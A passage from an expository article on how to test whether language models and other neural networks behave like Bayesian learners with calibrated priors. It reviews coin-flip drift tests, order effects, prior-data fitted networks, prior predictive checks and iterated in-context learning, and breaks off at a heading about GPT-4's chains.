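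One statistic detects drift by subtracting the average of the second half of each continuation from the average of the first half. The other compares how often a 1 comes right after a 1 with how often a 1 comes some fixed number of flips later. A model that repeated its previous flip 60% of the time would show no drift, since it would still produce equal numbers of 0s and 1s. But the second statistic would detect the repetition, because after a 1, the chance of another 1 would be 60% on the next flip and only 52% on the one after.

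Even a perfect Bayesian would not score exactly zero on a finite sample. Falck and colleagues therefore generate 300 equally large sets of continuations from a reference Bayesian model with a uniform prior, and check whether the language model's statistics fall within the range that covers 95% of them. The choice of reference prior hardly matters. When Beta(1,11) replaced the uniform prior, the limits of that range moved by only about one ten-thousandth in one of their settings. This makes the test robust, but it also means the test gives almost no information about which prior a model has.

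The tests covered six models: Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The coins landed on 1 with probability 30%, 50% or 70%. After seeing 50 real flips, most models stayed within the limits when they generated 25 more. GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 flips. In another run, the open models saw 100 real flips and generated 1,000 more, and their forecasts drifted steadily towards 1.

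The Gaussian task was harder. The models were given 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve with an unknown mean and a stated variance of 1, and generated 50 more. When the true mean was −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test. GPT-3.5's numbers varied too little, with a variance of only 0.71. No prior over the mean could have produced a variance this low, because a Bayesian's forecasts include the stated variance of 1 plus some uncertainty about the mean. When the true mean was 0, models often passed the test when the continuations were short.

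The last task involved an invented disease that affected 30% of patients without fever and 70% of patients with fever. Falck and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on this task, and both departed from the Bayesian reference.

They also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as the number of real flips grew. GPT-3.5 was too confident after a few flips, which could mean that it had a strong prior close to the truth. But such a prior would also have made it more certain after many flips, and it was less certain than a Bayesian would be. A single prior seems unlikely to explain both results.

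The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than they look. Falck and colleagues point out that a model might usually behave like a Bayesian but occasionally lapse. If the chance of a lapse is 1% per flip, 22% of 25-flip continuations will contain at least one, and so will 63% of 100-flip continuations. A tester who finds a failure at 100 flips can't tell from that alone whether the model has no prior or has one that it applies imperfectly. The Gaussian failures are harder to explain this way, since they appeared in shorter continuations and after more data.

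### Tests on later models

These six models date from 2020 to 2023 and are far weaker than the models of 2026. Training models to follow instructions may also have hurt their performance, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two trained this way, did worst overall. The results may therefore not carry over to models trained differently.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a related test on two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They had each model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, adding each answer to the prompt. Because the options were fixed, they could read the model's exact probabilities instead of estimating them from samples. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Putting a few independently sampled answers in the prompt beforehand removed much of the drift, and fine-tuning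 the model to match its own later probabilities removed more.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent belief all along and needs a few steps to reach it. Their accuracy figures make this doubtful. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78% of the time when asked once. The answer it favoured over a long unaided series was right only 50% of the time, so its probabilities settled on worse answers than it gave when asked once. With five sampled answers in the prompt, accuracy returned to 78%, but the calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.20, though it fell on the other two question sets. They conclude that coherence does not guarantee calibration.

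Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and repeated answers to one question are unusual data. Other researchers have adapted the test to different behaviour. *Martingale Score* (2025) examines whether a reasoning model's initial opinion predicts which way its opinion will move as it reasons. A Bayesian's initial opinion would not predict this, because a Bayesian would already have made any change it could foresee. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) applies the test to transformers that choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards, and checks whether imagined experience changes their choices on average.

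### Does sensitivity to order matter?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that language models are not exact Bayesians, but argue that the departures often add little to log loss. A forecaster's log loss depends on the probabilities it gives to the observations that occur, and not directly on what it would have predicted if the same data had come in another order.

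Order effects provably add to a model's average log loss, by an amount that can be calculated. For a given set of examples, take the average extra log loss, compared with the right forecast, of a model that sees them in one random order. This equals the extra loss that would remain if the model averaged its forecasts over all the orders, plus the gain from averaging. Suppose the right forecast for a defect is 10%, and the model says 5% for one order of two examples and 15% for the other. The averaged forecast is exactly right, so the order effect accounts for all the extra loss, which is 0.023 bits per forecast. A bit is the log loss from giving an event a probability of one half.

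Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on coin flips, mixing 1% uniform guessing into the models' forecasts to rule out extreme probabilities. After 256 flips, the models' log loss was only 0.020 and 0.011 bits higher, respectively, than that of a Bayesian reference. With four possible outcomes instead of two, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

Almost any sensible method gives good forecasts after 256 flips, so the results for short sequences are more informative. After four flips, the models' forecasts were clearly closer to the Bayesian reference than to the observed frequency, which gives zero probability to any outcome that has not yet occurred. However, the experiment could barely distinguish the reference prior, Beta(½,½), from a uniform one, so it does not establish which prior best describes the models' behavior.

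The order effects come largely from the way transformers represent position. When Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers without position information, the order effects disappeared except for rounding error. In Qwen2.5-7B, they made every example appear to be at the same position in the prompt. This made the model's forecasts more exchangeable, reducing their variance across orders by a factor of about 21, but slightly less accurate as measured by log loss.

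On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples improved the log loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212 (in natural logarithms). The gain was larger for questions with retrieved documents in the prompt. It was about 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.014 for Llama-3.1-8B. Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026) found in *Predictable Compression Failures* that on such questions, the spread of answers across orders grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages.

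This is a good answer to anyone who thinks order effects make a model's forecasts useless, but a weaker one to Falck and colleagues. They shuffled the observed flips for every continuation, so their statistics already average over order, and the models still failed. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, separate the requirement that reordering the examples should not change a forecast from the requirement that imagined data should not change it on average. They approximate the first by shuffling and averaging. Shuffling does not guarantee the second, so they use only imagined data that roughly satisfy it.

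Chlon and colleagues also scored each forecast after real data and did not let the models continue from their own output. A model can do well when scored this way and still fail a test that uses its own output. Suppose a model computes the correct Bayesian forecast from a uniform prior and then adds five percentage points to the chance of heads. After 25 heads in 50 real flips, it forecasts 55% instead of 50%, which worsens its expected score by only 0.007 bits, well below what Chlon and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5. But when the model generates its own flips, the extra heads become data and push the next forecasts up. Its average forecast is about 60% after 100 generated flips and about 70% after 1,000. Falck and colleagues' test would usually detect this drift with 200 continuations of 100 flips.

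A small log loss is enough for predicting the next patient from real patients, and it is reasonable to describe a model that achieves it as having an approximate prior. The drift also matters when the model fills in 50 missing patients, or when someone tries to infer its prior from long continuations, since part of what they infer will be accumulated error.

### Checking the computation against a stated prior

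When the prior is known, a stricter test is to check whether the model's posterior is correct for that prior. Simulation-based calibration does this by ranking each simulated true value among samples from the computed posterior.

Once the data are fixed, the true value is a random draw from the correct posterior. If the algorithm also draws, say, 99 independent samples from that posterior, the true value is interchangeable with them, so it is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. A histogram of ranks over many simulations should therefore be flat. Besides posteriors that are too narrow, the histogram can reveal ones that are too wide, which make it high in the middle, and estimates that are too high or too low on average, which make it slope.

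Falck and colleagues use the same symmetry to prove a simpler relation. The variance of the correct posterior equals the squared error of its mean when both are averaged over datasets simulated from the prior. The table applies this relation to samples of ten parts. The stated error is the square root of the average posterior variance, and the actual error is the root-mean-square distance between the estimate and the true defect rate.

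| Learner with the prior Beta(2,2) | True defect rates drawn from | Stated error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | Beta(2,2) | 12.0 points | 12.0 points |
| Counts every part three times | Beta(2,2) | 7.5 points | 12.8 points |
| Exact arithmetic | Beta(1,9) | 10.3 points | 13.4 points |

Simulation-based calibration covers only the first two rows, and it would catch the counting bug because the learner with the bug is overconfident. In the last row, which uses the factories' actual defect rates, the exact learner is overconfident too.

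### Networks trained on a known prior

Simulation-based calibration can't be applied directly to a language model because it has no stated prior to draw from. Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) do have one, so they show what results the tests give when a model was trained to act on a prior.

To train a PFN, a program draws a task from the chosen prior, such as a defect rate from Beta(2,2), and generates a dataset from that task. The network receives part of the dataset and forecasts a held-out outcome. An optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce the log loss, and the process repeats with fresh datasets, often millions of times. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a user can input a real dataset and get forecasts in one pass.

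No one programs Bayes' theorem into the network, but it must produce the Bayesian forecast to minimize its loss. Among the synthetic factories whose first ten parts are sound, the next part is defective in one case out of seven. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the best forecast after ten sound parts is 1/7, which is also what Bayes' theorem gives for a Beta(2,2) prior. The same reasoning applies to every other dataset the program can produce. A real network only approximates the Bayesian forecasts, because its size and training are limited.

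In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) checked how close the approximation is by recovering the prior from the network. They trained a transformer on coin flips, drawing each coin's probability of landing on 1 from a uniform prior. Then they had it generate long sequences from an empty input and recorded the share of 1s in each. By de Finetti's theorem, these shares are draws from the implicit prior. They closely followed the uniform distribution. When the input contained 5 ones and 27 zeros, the shares closely followed Beta(6,28), the correct posterior.

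Matching a network's forecasts is a weaker test, because different beliefs can lead to the same forecast. A person who knows a coin is fair and a person who knows it has either two heads or two tails both give the first flip a 50% chance of heads. But if they continued the sequence, one would write a mixture of heads and tails and the other would only repeat the first result.

The recovered prior sometimes differed from the one the program used. In other experiments, Aswadi and colleagues trained networks only on a fixed list of tasks drawn from a broad distribution, so the true training prior was the list itself. The networks' posteriors matched this prior when the list was short, but moved towards the broad distribution with longer lists, as if the networks had generalized beyond their training tasks. With lists of intermediate length, a network first behaved as if its prior were the broad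 distribution and, after more training, as if it were the list. So even when the program is known, the implicit prior can depend on when training stops.

The method's results were also hard to interpret on unfamiliar data. For a network trained on eight linear regression tasks, the method recovered the right posterior on data from those tasks. On data from other tasks, the recovered distribution matched neither the posterior from a prior over the eight tasks nor the one from the broad distribution. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the network was using some third prior or whether its continuations were no longer exchangeable, in which case the recovered distribution would not be a posterior.

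The evidence for larger PFNs is incomplete. *Position* (2025), which argues for building Bayesian prediction on PFNs, reports that the average spread of their forecasts shrinks slightly over the first few imagined observations and then holds steady, a mild violation of the martingale property. Aswadi and colleagues report that more demanding tests on TabPFN, a leading PFN for tabular data, have been inconclusive because they need too many simulated continuations.

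### Recovering uncertainty from a PFN

A PFN's forecast for a single outcome mixes two kinds of uncertainty. If it forecasts a wide range of prices for a house, this may be because similar houses sell for very different prices, or because it was given data on few similar houses. More data would reduce only the second kind. A user can't separate the two from the forecast alone, and so can't tell how far to trust the PFN's estimate of the average price.

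A martingale posterior separates them by simulating further data. One draws an outcome from the forecast, adds it to the data, updates the forecast, and repeats these steps many times. The long-run average of the outcomes is one plausible value for the true average. Repeating the whole simulation gives many such values, and their spread measures the uncertainty that more data could remove. If the forecasts come from exact Bayesian updating, the distribution of these values is the ordinary posterior.

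Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, saw two obstacles to doing this with a PFN. Transformers can violate the martingale property, and rerunning the network for every imagined outcome takes too much computation. They therefore use the PFN only for the first forecast. After that, they repeatedly draw a value from the current forecast and use a fixed formula to mix in a narrow bump around it, with a weight that shrinks at each step. The bumps are shaped so that their average over all the values that could be drawn equals the current forecast, which means the updates satisfy the martingale property exactly, whatever the PFN's first forecast.

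In simulations, Nagler and Rügamer's 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time in most settings, and about 80% in the worst ones, which had only 50 observations. Coverage depends heavily on the PFN's first forecast. It fell when they artificially narrowed that forecast by a fifth and rose when they widened it by a quarter.

They also tried eight real datasets. The intervals for TabPFN's estimates of the 90th percentile had coverage between 79% and 99%, compared with 57% to 90% for a bootstrap, which refits the model to resampled data. The true percentiles are unknown in real data, so they used estimates from a second PFN with four times as much data in their place. Both PFNs have the same prior, and if it led them to similar errors, the intervals could appear to have good coverage while missing the true percentiles.

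Every test in this section has the same limitation. A PFN that had learned Beta(2,2) perfectly would pass them all, and its long continuations would accurately reproduce that prior's hump around 50%, even though the factories' actual defect rates average 10%.

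## Sampling what a network favours before training

Testing whether a prior matches the world requires real data. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, proposed comparing the data with the predictions a model makes before it is fitted to any. This prior predictive check works for the factory learner and for a neural network whose weights are still random.

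### Box's prior predictive check

The tester draws an explanation from the prior, simulates a dataset from it, and repeats this many times. She then chooses a statistic, such as the number of defects, and calculates it for each simulated dataset and for the real one. If the real value is extreme compared with the simulated values, the model fails the check.

Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, also give an overall version of the check that needs no special statistic. It adds up the probabilities, under the model, of all datasets that are no more likely than the real one. They warn that if the total is very small, Bayes' theorem will still produce a posterior, but for a model "of questionable relevance".

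The factory example needs no simulation because its probabilities have a simple formula. With the prior Beta(2,2), the learner assigns probability (r + 1)(11 − r)/286 to finding r defects in a batch of ten parts. The table compares these probabilities with how often each result occurs when the factories' defect rates follow Beta(1,9).

| Defects in a batch of ten | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
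|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner expects | 3.8% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 11.2% | 12.2% | 56.3% |
| Actual frequency | 47.4% | 26.3% | 13.9% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 2.2% |

The two rows look very different, but the difference is hard to detect from a single batch. If the batch has no defects, the overall check adds the 3.8% probability of no defects to the equal probability of ten defects and gets 7.7%. No other batch would give a lower figure, and testers usually reject a model only below 5%, so the check can never reject Beta(2,2) at that threshold from one batch of ten.

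Inspecting more parts from the same factory may not help either. Suppose the factory's defect rate is exactly 10%, the average for all factories. Beta(2,2) gives a probability of 2.8% each to rates below 10% and rates above 90%, so the check would give about 5.6% even after a million parts.

A few batches from different factories are enough to test the learner's calibration. If five out of ten batches are clean, the learner would have given five or more a probability of about 1 in 55,000. Out of a hundred batches, about 47 will be clean, but the learner predicts about four and gives 47 or more a probability below 1 in 10^38.

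Passing the check can mean very little. In *Bayesian Model Checking*, a guide for people who test equipment for the US Department of Homeland Security, Theimer (2022) points out that a uniform prior makes every number of successes equally likely, so no result is surprising and the overall check always gives 100%. A uniform prior would therefore pass on any single batch of parts, but it would fail on a hundred batches because it predicts that only nine of them will be clean.

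The check is better at detecting a prior that is too confident. Theimer gives the example of a system that must work more than 90% of the time and an analyst whose prior is Beta(99,1), as if she had seen 99 successes in 100 trials. Even if only 68 of 80 new trials (85%) succeed, her posterior probability that the system meets the requirement is still above 90%. Box's check rejects this prior but doesn't supply a better one, and Theimer warns against using the same data to build a new model and to test it.

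The result also depends on which statistic the tester checks. A learner that assumed a defect rate of exactly 10% in every factory would correctly predict an average of one defect per batch. But it would predict that 35% of batches are clean, when 47% are, and that 1.3% have four or more defects, when 5.4% do. A tester who looked only at the average would miss that defect rates differ between factories.

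A failed check does not always mean the prior is wrong. If defective parts come in runs, more batches will be free of defects than the learner predicts, even if its prior for defect rates is perfect. Bailey and Box therefore recommend first checking the assumptions about how data vary around the truth, and examining the prior only if those assumptions are sound.

### Random weights and image classes

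For a neural network, a draw from the prior is a random setting of the weights. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, applied the check to ResNet-20, a small image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten equally common classes. They drew every weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, a common choice, and recorded how the network's predictions for the 50,000 training images were spread across the classes.

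A typical draw from the prior gave high probability to the same few classes for every image. The favoured classes varied from draw to draw, so the average over 100 draws was close to the correct 10% per class. The prior therefore passes a check on the average but not on individual draws.

As a simplified example, suppose each draw ignores the image, gives 90% probability to one class picked at random, and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The forecast for the first image is 10% for each class, which is right. But if that image turns out to be a ship, the forecast probability that the next one is also a ship rises to 81%, when it should stay at 10%.

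Wenzel and colleagues ran this check because their Bayesian neural networks performed worse than single trained networks. A Bayesian network averages the predictions of many weight settings, in proportion to their posterior probability, and in theory this should beat training a single network. Performance improved when they used a "cold posterior", which is the posterior raised to the power 1/T for a temperature T below 1. At T = 1/10, this is equivalent to counting every training image ten times and sharpening the prior to match. The counting bug also improved the factory learner's estimate after ten clean parts, because overcounting offset its bad prior. A bad prior could likewise explain why overcounting helps the networks.

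Faulty computation was another possible explanation, so Wenzel and colleagues tested it with artificial data generated from the prior itself, which made the prior calibrated by construction. Small networks then predicted best at T = 1, without any overcounting, and a more exact sampling method gave nearly the same results. Faulty computation is therefore an unlikely explanation, at least for networks of that size.

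The case against the prior is weaker than the random draws suggest. Changing the variance of the Gaussian did not remove the effect. Data should also quickly correct the prior's assumption that all images belong to a few classes, since a few dozen labelled images contradict it and the network had 50,000. If the prior still does harm after that many images, the harm probably comes from a less obvious feature that the check did not measure. Wenzel and colleagues conclude that the prior may not be the only cause.

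Adlam, Snoek and Smith later gave a different explanation in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020). They argue that common priors imply too many wrong labels. CIFAR-10 has very accurate labels, so each one should have more weight than such a prior allows, and a cold posterior provides that extra weight.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) attributes the effect largely to data augmentation, which adds flipped and shifted copies of the training images, and finds no strong evidence that Gaussian priors are particularly bad. But augmentation cannot explain all of Wenzel and colleagues' results, because they also found the effect in a text classifier trained without augmentation.

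The most direct test is to change the prior and see whether the effect disappears. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021), priors that allow occasional very large weights removed the effect in fully connected networks, where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. In ResNets, which Wenzel and colleagues had used for images, priors with correlated weights improved predictions but slightly increased the effect. So the prior seems to cause the effect in some architectures, but a better prior does not always remove the need for overcounting.

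### A preference for simple functions

The share of images in each class is only one feature of the function a network computes. For a small enough problem, a tester can record the whole function. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. Seven such inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such lists.

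They drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and counted how often each function appeared. They measured each function's complexity, K, by how well its list of answers compresses. A list that repeats a short pattern compresses well, so its function has low complexity.

The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity K, with an upper limit of 2^(−aK + b), where a and b are constants. A function with a probability far below 1 in 100 million will almost never appear, so direct counting can cover only the most common functions, and the probabilities of the rest are extrapolations.

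Whether this preference is strong enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions depends on a. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If a = 1, it also halves the probability of each one, so every level of complexity is about equally likely. If a = 0.9, functions with 100 extra bits of complexity are together about 1,000 times more likely. Most random draws are then complex, even though any particular simple function is still much more likely than any particular complex one.

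Mingard and colleagues could adjust this preference by changing the spread of the random weights. With a standard deviation of 1, the probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity. Larger weights push this kind of network into a regime physicists call chaotic, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and a falls below 1. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still an estimated 10^25 times more probable than average, but most of the functions drawn were complex.

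They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and picking one at random would be no better than guessing, as in the number puzzle. The networks with the stronger bias towards simplicity made far fewer errors on simple targets, but both versions did badly on very complex ones.

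The prior also predicted how complex the trained networks would be. A function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m, so one that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples about 0.1% of the time. For each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior probability by this chance of fitting, averaged over the five most accurate functions at that level. The result captured the main trends in what gradient descent found, for several targets and training-set sizes and for both weight settings.

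This is good evidence that, in small networks, much of the bias is present before training. But the prediction is coarse, since it gives only the complexity of the learned function, not the function itself. For images of digits and objects, Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the chance of fitting, and could show only that a wider spread of initial weights made random networks more complex and trained ones less accurate. They also expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds.

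### Does a simple prior match the world?

Mingard and colleagues suggest that because neural networks succeed on so many scientific problems, their biases must reflect something deep about the structure of nature. This success shows that the biases are useful for those problems. It is weaker evidence that they are calibrated, because researchers publish successes more often than failures, and because a miscalibrated prior can predict well given enough data.

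A network that favours simple functions can also give too much probability to simple functions that are rare in practice. Suppose one of these networks receives seven yes-or-no facts about a part and predicts whether it is defective. The random weights are symmetrical around zero, and reversing the signs in the last layer turns every "yes" into a "no", so every function is exactly as probable as its opposite. "Every part is defective" is therefore as probable as "every part is sound", and the network, averaged over its random weights, predicts that half of all parts are defective. The factory learner with Beta(2,2) makes the same mistake. A stronger simplicity bias can't correct it, because a function and its opposite are equally simple.

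The steepness of the preference has a stronger theoretical justification. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, reports that the priors of untrained networks follow Zipf's law, in which the tenth most probable function is a tenth as probable as the first, and the hundredth is a hundredth as probable. He proves that efficient learning requires such a prior. If the probabilities fall more slowly, errors remain, and if they fall faster, the learner underfits many targets. But Zipf's law does not determine which functions come first. Shuffling the functions among the ranks could produce a prior that still follows the law but favours patterns that never occur in practice.

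Testing calibration would require counting how many real tasks fall at each level of complexity and comparing those shares with the probabilities the network assigns to each level. The nearly flat prior implies that a task is about as likely to be very complex as very simple. Mingard and colleagues ran a different test, measuring errors on chosen targets. They also note that all learners do equally badly when averaged over every possible target, so any advantage from favouring simple functions depends on which targets occur in the real world.

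### The prior's score on real data

Random draws show what a prior favours, but they do not reduce its fit to a single number. The marginal likelihood does. It is the probability that the model gave to the real data in advance:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ.

The negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood is the total log loss of the model's successive forecasts. One clean batch of ten is about 12 times more probable under Beta(1,9) than under Beta(2,2), so someone who thought the two priors equally plausible should now give Beta(1,9) a probability of 92%. The same batch was weak evidence in Box's check because that check doesn't compare the prior with a rival.

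For the networks with yes-or-no inputs, the marginal likelihood p(y) is the probability that random weights fit the whole training set. Mingard and colleagues cite a bound showing that the error on new inputs is at most about −ln p(y)/m, where m is the number of training examples. If random weights fit 64 examples once in a billion draws, the bound is about 32%. If all functions were equally likely, it would be 69%, which is higher than the error rate from guessing.

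*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) shows that choosing between models by their marginal likelihood can select the worse predictor. The marginal likelihood depends on every prediction from the first observation onwards, while a user cares about predictions after training. If one factory produces 50 defects in 1,000 parts, the data are about 20 times more probable under Beta(1,9) than under Beta(2,2), although the two learners' next forecasts are almost the same, at 5.0% and 5.2%.

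In that example the better prior also gives the better forecast, but Lotfi and colleagues built one where the model with the lower marginal likelihood forecasts better. They generated 100 noisy points from a curve made of waves of nine frequencies, and fitted two models, one with all nine frequencies and one with only the lowest three. The nine-frequency model recovered the curve much better. But its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the simpler model, so the simpler model gave the data a probability about 65 billion times higher. The nine-frequency model was already predicting new points better after about 50 points, but its marginal likelihood didn't overtake the simpler model's until there were 297.

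The cause was a miscalibrated prior. Lotfi and colleagues had drawn the true waves so that higher frequencies were much weaker, with a typical size of 1/81 for the ninth. Both models used a typical size of 1 for every frequency. The nine-frequency model's prior therefore favoured large, rapid swings, and its early predictions were terrible. When Lotfi and colleagues gave it the correct sizes, it predicted well with few points and with many. The low marginal likelihood was therefore a correct sign of a bad prior, but a user with 100 points would still have got better predictions from the nine-frequency model, even with that prior.

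Lotfi and colleagues recommend scoring only the predictions made after the model has seen some data. When the score left out the first 84 points, the nine-frequency model did better, with 28.9 against 11.45. This conditional score is a better guide for choosing a trained model but a worse test of the prior, because it discards the predictions that the prior influences most.

They found a similar conflict in 25 image classifiers. Classifiers with a higher marginal likelihood were more accurate when the prior kept the weights small, but less accurate when it allowed large weights. The prior had little effect on accuracy. Nobody can compute the marginal likelihood of such networks exactly, and the usual approximation heavily penalizes models with many weights, which may explain part of the reversal.

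A high marginal likelihood can also come from choosing the prior after seeing the data. A prior that puts all its probability on one function that memorizes the data will score very well, but its predictions on other inputs will be useless. The score is evidence about a prior only to the extent that the prior was chosen without using the same data.

### Architecture and initial weights

All these random draws combine an architecture with a particular distribution of initial weights. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested how much each contributes to inductive bias. They trained 430 models from four common architectures using meta-learning, which adjusts a network's initial weights over many practice tasks until it can learn a new task from a few examples. They also adjusted the learning rates.

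One task was to infer a rule, such as "red and not striped", from labelled objects. With five examples and random initial weights, accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 64% to 73%, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects appeared as pictures or as strings of bits. With meta-learned weights, accuracy ranged from 82% to 86% after one step, and most of the difference between architectures disappeared.

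Architecture mattered more when the new tasks differed from the practice tasks. The models also learned to recognize handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. When the practice tasks came only from ancient alphabets instead of all the training alphabets, accuracy fell from 95% to 90% for convolutional networks, which are designed for images, and from 90% to 55% for transformers. In an arithmetic task, every architecture failed badly when the test problems were far outside the range of the practice problems.

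A prior measured with random weights therefore depends on how the network is initialized, and the same architecture can have a very different prior after meta-learning. Nor does such a measurement give the prior of a trained language model, which has to be recovered from the model's answers. Once the initial weights are fixed, there are also no random weights to sample, because the network starts from a single function. Its preferences then show only in how it learns.

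### Finding the functions a learner generalizes best

*Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits* (Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham, 2023) studies learning directly. One network, the meta-learner, assigns labels to a set of inputs. Another, the learner, trains on about 30 of the labelled inputs and predicts the labels of others. The meta-learner then adjusts its labels to reduce the learner's errors, and the cycle repeats with a fresh copy of the learner. The process ends with a function that the learner can generalize from very few examples.

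Without a constraint on the labels, the meta-learner would give every input the same label, which is trivial to learn. Dorrell and colleagues therefore add a penalty that forces the labels to spread evenly between −1 and 1. To find more functions, they train more meta-learners, each with a penalty for resembling the earlier ones.

They first tried the method on learners whose biases mathematicians can already calculate. For linear regression, it found a linear function. For kernel regression, a more flexible method, with inputs on the surface of a sphere, theory predicts that the easiest functions to learn vary as slowly as possible across the sphere, and the function it found matched almost perfectly. They then used a small convolutional network as the learner, with unlabelled images of handwritten 0s and 1s. The function the method found separated the two digits with 99% accuracy, so the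 labelling that was easy for this network to learn was nearly the one people use.

The method also captures biases from the training procedure, which sampling an untrained network does not. But it requires a choice of inputs, and for complicated inputs the resulting functions can be very hard to interpret. It identifies which functions are easy to learn but does not assign them probabilities. A tester could therefore use it to discover that a learner favours the wrong kind of function, but would need another method to compare the strength of that preference with frequencies in the world.

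## Recovering a language model's prior and comparing it with known frequencies

A tester can find a trained language model's prior by inferring it from the model's answers or by asking the model to state it. Psychologists face the same problem with people, and one of their experiments is a good template for comparing a prior with real frequencies.

### People's predictions of everyday quantities

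Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates questions such as to what age a 61-year-old man will live, or how much a film will earn in total if it has earned $10 million so far. They compared the answers with the best possible predictions calculated from real records, including life tables, the earnings of 5,302 films and the lengths of 1,000 poems.

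The calculation uses Bayes' theorem. Let T be the total (a man's lifespan, for example) and t the amount so far (his age now). The prior p(T) is the real distribution of totals. The likelihood assumes that we observe t at a random moment, so every value from 0 to T is equally likely and has density 1/T. The posterior is proportional to p(T)/T for totals above t, and the best guess is its median.

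Different priors lead to very different prediction rules. Lifespans roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 16, so the best guess for a person's lifespan is near the mean if they are young and a little above their current age if they are old. Film takings follow a power law, in which most films earn little and a few earn enormous amounts, so the best guess for a film's total is about 1.5 times its takings so far. Applied to people, the film rule would predict that a 10-year-old will die at 15 and a 75-year-old at 112.

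The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the best predictions for lifespans, film takings, film running times, poem lengths and the career lengths of US representatives. They were also close for cake baking times, which follow a distribution that no simple formula describes.

The students did worse on the reigns of pharaohs. The best rule here is to add a constant to the years a pharaoh has already ruled. The students did roughly that, but their constant was too large. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked another 35 students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, the median answer was 30 years, while the records imply about 16. For a pharaoh who has already ruled for 11 years, the real distribution gives a best guess of 17.5 years for the total reign, and a prior centred on 30 gives 23.4. The students' predictions were close to the second figure. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest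 that people reasoned from modern monarchs and did not allow enough for the shorter lives of ancient Egyptians. The students therefore used their prior correctly, and it had the right shape, but its scale was too large.

The good results apply more to the group than to individual students. Each student answered one question about each quantity, and each median combines the answers of a few dozen students, so students with quite different priors could together produce an accurate median.

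### Iterated in-context learning

Predictions like these can confirm a prior that the tester already has in mind, but they do not reveal an unknown one directly. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists had used to draw samples from people's priors. To recover a model's prior for men's lifespans, the tester follows these steps:

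1. Pick a starting age and ask the model how long a man of that age will live.
2. Draw a new age at random between 1 and the lifespan the model predicted.
3. Ask the model again with the new age, and repeat.

Suppose the first age is 40 and the model predicts a lifespan of 78. The tester draws a number between 1 and 78, say 23, and asks about a man of 23. If the model now predicts 71, the tester draws the next age from 1 to 71. Each prompt includes only the current age, not the model's earlier predictions. After enough rounds, the predicted lifespans should be samples from the model's prior.

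This procedure recovers the model's prior if each answer is a random draw from the model's posterior. Suppose the lifespans at some step already follow the prior. Drawing an age for each one gives pairs that follow the joint distribution of lifespans and ages. Replacing each lifespan with a new draw from the posterior for its age leaves that distribution unchanged, so the new lifespans also follow the prior. A chain that starts from a different distribution moves towards the prior, because each answer combines the latest data with the prior and the starting point has less and less influence. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

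The factory learner shows how quickly this can happen. A tester gives it a batch of ten parts, draws a defect rate from its posterior, simulates another ten parts at that rate, and repeats. With the prior Beta(2,2), each round moves the average defect rate two sevenths of the way towards 50%. Chains that start at 10% average 49.3% after twelve rounds. The tester could recover the learner's prior this way without knowing anything about it beforehand, and then see that it doesn't match the factories' defect rates.

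### What GPT-4's chains settled on

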